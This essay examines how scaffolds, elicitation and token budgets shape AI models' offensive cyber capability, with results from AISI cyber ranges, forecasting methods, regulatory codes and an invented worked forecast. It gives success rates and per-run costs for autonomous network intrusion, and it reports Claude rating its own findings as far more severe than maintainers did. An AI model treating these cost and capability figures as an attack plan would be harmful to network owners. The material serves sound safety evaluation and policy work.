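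A fair comparison would need a common set of targets. Semgrep tried this for one type of web flaw, which lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. However, Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, so the ranking doesn't separate the model from its scaffold. Semgrep also graded Mythos by a different method from the others.

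False-alarm rates are also hard to determine from these reports. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" includes duplicates and findings that maintainers chose not to fix. Help Net Security warned that the reviewed findings in an earlier batch were probably not a random sample. If none of the unreviewed findings were valid, the valid share of all candidates would be 16%. This is very unlikely, but the published counts don't rule it out.

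A finding can also be valid but less serious than claimed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical.

Most field reports leave out failed searches, so readers can't tell a system that finds one flaw in ten runs from one that needs ten thousand. Anthropic gives unusually helpful figures for OpenBSD and Linux, but it doesn't publish a full record of which projects it searched, for how long and with what result. Fort likewise gives no count of the real flaws among the hundreds of FreeBSD findings that nobody reviewed.

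The cost figures also leave out human effort. Anthropic paid security firms to reproduce findings and write reports, and Fort personally reviewed the best candidates, but neither account gives the hours. Model fees of $100 or $20,000 are therefore only part of what a confirmed flaw cost, and possibly the smaller part.

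## Forecasting dangerous capabilities when models and scaffolds both change

A developer about to release a model has to consider what people will be able to do with it a year later, when they will probably have better scaffolds and larger budgets. A government planning its cyber defences also has to allow for models that don't exist yet. Both need to know where past gains came from, because models and scaffolds may improve at different speeds.

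### Two forecasts for one benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for agents with the best elicitation publicly known. Elicitation made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified in the paper's own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

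The method has two steps. The first predicts a leading model's rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and it uses the Elo system familiar from chess. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score. With $x$ for the release date, $z$ for the rating and $y$ for the score,

$$z = a + bx, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+kz)}}.$$

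The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ to past results.

When fitted to older models and used to predict newer models' scores on six standard language-model benchmarks, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing the rating with a summary of each model's benchmark results reduced the error to 8.2, but ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of these predictions were only two months ahead, and none were for an agent benchmark, so they are weak evidence about forecasting agent performance a year in advance.

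For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in one scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
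|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench score, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast date for reaching 90% shifts by almost two years depending on the elicitation level. Each date is also uncertain, and the 95% range for the high-elicitation forecast runs from October 2025 to September 2027.

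The low-elicitation forecast keeps the scaffold fixed, so its trend comes from the models. The high-elicitation forecast mixes model and scaffold improvements, because almost every leaderboard score comes from a different scaffold. It predicts the best public result, but not how fast scores would rise if scaffolds stopped improving. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap between the two forecasts is smaller on Cybench because people had put far less work into eliciting good results there, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that better scaffolds would add little.

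By January 2026, the SWE-bench Verified forecast for strong elicitation had turned out slightly too high, and the one for simple elicitation much too low. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The same model solved about 74% in mini-swe-agent, which gives it only a command line. The gap between simple and strong elicitation was therefore about 7 points, compared with the 33 points forecast.

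The most likely reason is that newer models reason at length before they act. Pimpale and colleagues had said this could make their forecasts too low. But mini-swe-agent also allows longer runs than their scaffold did, which may explain part of the 20-point miss. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that a simple scaffold would stay as far behind as it was in 2024 would have badly underestimated what it could do.

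### What AISI's tests hold fixed

AISI uses a checklist for elicitation experiments. Its researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test tasks separate from those used to develop prompts. They fix obvious failures before drawing conclusions, and they report attempts that didn't help as well as those that did. These rules make it harder to mistake a lucky prompt for a real gain.

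AISI also varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. It suggests that such experiments could help with forecasting too, because what a model can do with a lot of help today may indicate what later models will do with little. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an elaborate scaffold to reach 62.2%, and a later model passed that score with only a command line. One benchmark is not enough to show how reliable this pattern is or how long later models usually take to catch up.

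Evaluators can also increase the token budget. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Older and newer models both improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones made better use of them.

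Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with the 50-million limit, so a 1.25-billion-token run might cost around $250. An attacker with one valuable target could easily pay that, but an evaluator who needs ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would have to spend $250,000.

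Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest for attacking many targets, but an attacker determined to break into one particular target may spend far more.

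These tests don't completely isolate the effect of the token budget, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) also changed the scaffold, adding a tool that condenses the earlier record so that models could use so many tokens. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold design and model capability. However, its comparison of several models in the same type of scaffold suggests that making good use of a large budget depends on the model. AISI also notes that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, since METR's results suggest that some software tasks don't keep benefiting from more tokens.

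### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In early 2026, AISI compared seven models on it at equal token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. This was much smaller than the gain between models, but anyone willing to pay could raise the budget without waiting for a new model or writing a better scaffold.

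Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range that April. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. With so few attempts, a difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

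Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls, is the hardest range so far. Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its security design and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

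The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain the difference between the models, though it may have made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. The comparison also doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained from a better scaffold.

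Zero Energy is a poor guide to how fast capability is growing because the results went from no successes to all successes. Long attacks can produce such jumps even when a model improves gradually. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row and the agent can't retry. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of attacks, while one that does so 99% of the time will complete about 82%.

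Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a less abrupt change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. These results are more useful for forecasting than those from Zero Energy because they leave room to measure further gains. But GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the labels may not rank difficulty well.

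Once a model always succeeds, evaluators can still track how much each success costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run cost $168. If later systems do the same work for $20, more attackers will be able to afford it.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on elicitation, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover between 5 and 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

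Companies that sign the code agree to test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. It must at least match what the attackers in their risk scenarios could do and the scaffolds and tools the companies expect ordinary users to have. Testers need enough time, computing and engineering help to find faults that artificially lower scores. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

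The code requires a safety margin. In setting it, a company has to consider capabilities the tests may have failed to elicit, possible improvements after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

Companies also agree to update their reports if new tools, more computing power or better evaluation methods undermine their reasons for considering a model safe. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. A company could meet this requirement with a single date range, without separating the progress it expects in models from the progress it expects in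 scaffolds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states most of its thresholds in terms of "AI systems". It describes some potential misusers quite precisely, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs trying to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Part of its threshold for automated AI research applies only if models could replace Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that someone has reached a threshold, and these thresholds include no numerical allowance for better scaffolds.

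An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company keep its standard protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It also called for a new assessment after six months' worth of further training and elicitation improvements. Measuring those improvements in months is crude, but it ensured that the company could not rely on an old result indefinitely just because nobody had retrained the model.

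The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. It treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, but sets no numerical margin for this. It also says OpenAI will reassess its tests as elicitation improves. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the criteria for that level "with the right tools and access".

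Google DeepMind's February 2025 update to its Frontier Safety Framework leaves a margin of time by giving its early-warning tests alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it gets to a dangerous level and before the next round of tests. It also says that the company tries to give models suitable scaffolds, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. As with the EU code, the protection depends on how far below the dangerous level the company sets the alert.

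### Thresholds for models or for systems

These rules leave room for disagreement about whether a threshold should apply to a model as the developer tests it before release or to the best system anyone can build with that model.

The main argument for tying thresholds to models is that a developer controls its own model and can test it, add safeguards or decide not to release it. The best available system is under nobody's control and may change whenever someone publishes a new scaffold, so a developer could breach a rule tied to that system because of someone else's work. Regulators would also find it much easier to track a few leading models than thousands of scaffolds, many of them private.

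The argument for setting thresholds on systems is that the complete system does the damage. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that the unit of risk is increasingly the model together with its scaffold, tools and autonomy. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits if clients worry about more than a few models. But the evidence supports its point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have fallen well below a threshold of 50% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and well above it in another.

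A rule can make a model's developer responsible while basing the test on systems built around the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does this. The relevant chapter applies only to model developers, who are asked to consider the software people may build around a model and the computing power they may use to run it. The glossary also counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so a developer can't avoid the rules by testing its model without the tools that customers will have.

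This combination seems better than either position alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of scaffolds that appear after release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond by restricting access or monitoring use more closely, but it can't do that once it has released the weights. The margin for an open model therefore has to cover any scaffold improvements people might make while the model remains useful to them, which could be several years.

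### A worked forecast with invented numbers

The following example shows how an evaluator could forecast the two kinds of progress separately. Its test results, budgets and thresholds are invented. A developer has decided it will need stronger protections once attackers can break into 75 of 100 simulated company networks, and wants to know whether this could happen within 12 months.

The developer decides to represent a criminal group of three programmers who can spend two months building a scaffold and $200 in model fees on each network. A better-funded group would get higher scores, so a forecast for one attacker can understate the threat from another. A budget fixed in tokens is also misleading, because token prices fall. If $200 buys twice as many tokens next year, the attacker's results will improve even without a better model or scaffold.

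**Running existing tools without a model.** A fixed script running conventional scanners and attack tools breaks into 10 of the 100 networks. This baseline keeps the developer from crediting AI with attacks that were already possible, but it has to be fair. In the laboratory re-run of the AI Cyber Challenge, the fuzzer ran only on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. Giving the baseline that kind of help would understate the model's contribution, while leaving out a tool that the agent can use would overstate it.

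Forecasters can test several models in both a plain and a strong scaffold. The plain scaffold is a simple loop with a command line. The strong one is the best that the developer's engineers can build or find.

| Model | Released | Plain scaffold | Strong scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months ago | 18% | 24% |
| B | 6 months ago | 26% | 37% |
| C | Now | 36% | 52% |

If model C's 52 successes in the strong scaffold include the 10 from conventional tools, AI adds 42. The strong scaffold adds 6 points for model A, the oldest, and 16 for the newest, so testing only model A would have made scaffolds look unimportant. The results could also exaggerate the trend if engineers tuned the strong scaffold by studying model C's mistakes, which would give model C an advantage over the other two.

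**Projecting the two trends separately.** For the model trend, the developer keeps the strong scaffold fixed and compares models A and C. In log-odds, the score rises from −1.15 to 0.08, a gain of 1.23 a year. For the scaffold trend, it keeps model C fixed and also runs it in the best scaffold from a year ago. Suppose model C scores 44% there, or −0.24 in log-odds. The gain from a year of scaffold progress is then 0.32. If both trends continue, the log-odds of success after $t$ years will be

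$$\ell(t) = 0.08 + 1.23t + 0.32t.$$

Removing one of the trends shows what would happen if only models or only scaffolds kept improving.

| What improves | Success in 12 months | Time until 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds only, with model C | 60% | 38 months |
| Models only, in the plain scaffold | 59% | 21 months |
| Models only, in the strong scaffold | 79% | 10 months |
| Models and the strong scaffold | 84% | 8 months |

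In this example, holding back new models would cause a long delay, because scaffold progress alone would take more than three years to reach 75%. If the two trends were swapped, the delay would be much shorter. Shapley values for last year's gain are not enough to predict the delay, which also depends on whether models and scaffolds keep improving at last year's speed.

The formula assumes that the two trends are additive, but the test results show an interaction between model and scaffold. The forecast is too low if better scaffolds keep helping newer models more than older ones, and too high if newer models learn to do the scaffold's work themselves, as seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold trend is especially uncertain because it depends on only two scaffolds, and engineers built the older one for weaker models.

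With only 100 networks, sampling error alone could put the projection of 79% anywhere from about 60% to 90%, or roughly 0.9 in log-odds either way. The low-elicitation forecast by Pimpale and colleagues missed by about the same amount, since they predicted 54% and the score reached about 74%. Adding a margin of 0.9 to the combined forecast raises it from 84% to 93% and shortens the time to reach 75% from eight months to about one. A cautious developer would therefore start putting the protections in place now.

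A margin based on past errors won't cover a surprise larger than any so far, such as a new way of using compute that helps every model at once. But a very large margin would impose strict protections on models that turn out to be harmless, and people might stop taking the warnings seriously.

The developer should publish the 59% for the plain scaffold, the 84% central forecast and the 93% with the margin, along with the baseline, budget and scaffolds it used. The 59% describes an attacker who never gets beyond a simple scaffold, though readers could easily mistake it for the optimistic end of a single forecast. All three figures describe success against simulated networks, so the success rate against real companies with active defenders could be much lower.

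The developer then needs to repeat the tests, and the EU code's six-month limit would be a reasonable deadline. By then the central forecast is already 70%. If the new score is well above that, the developer can rerun model C in the new scaffold to find out which trend it underestimated.
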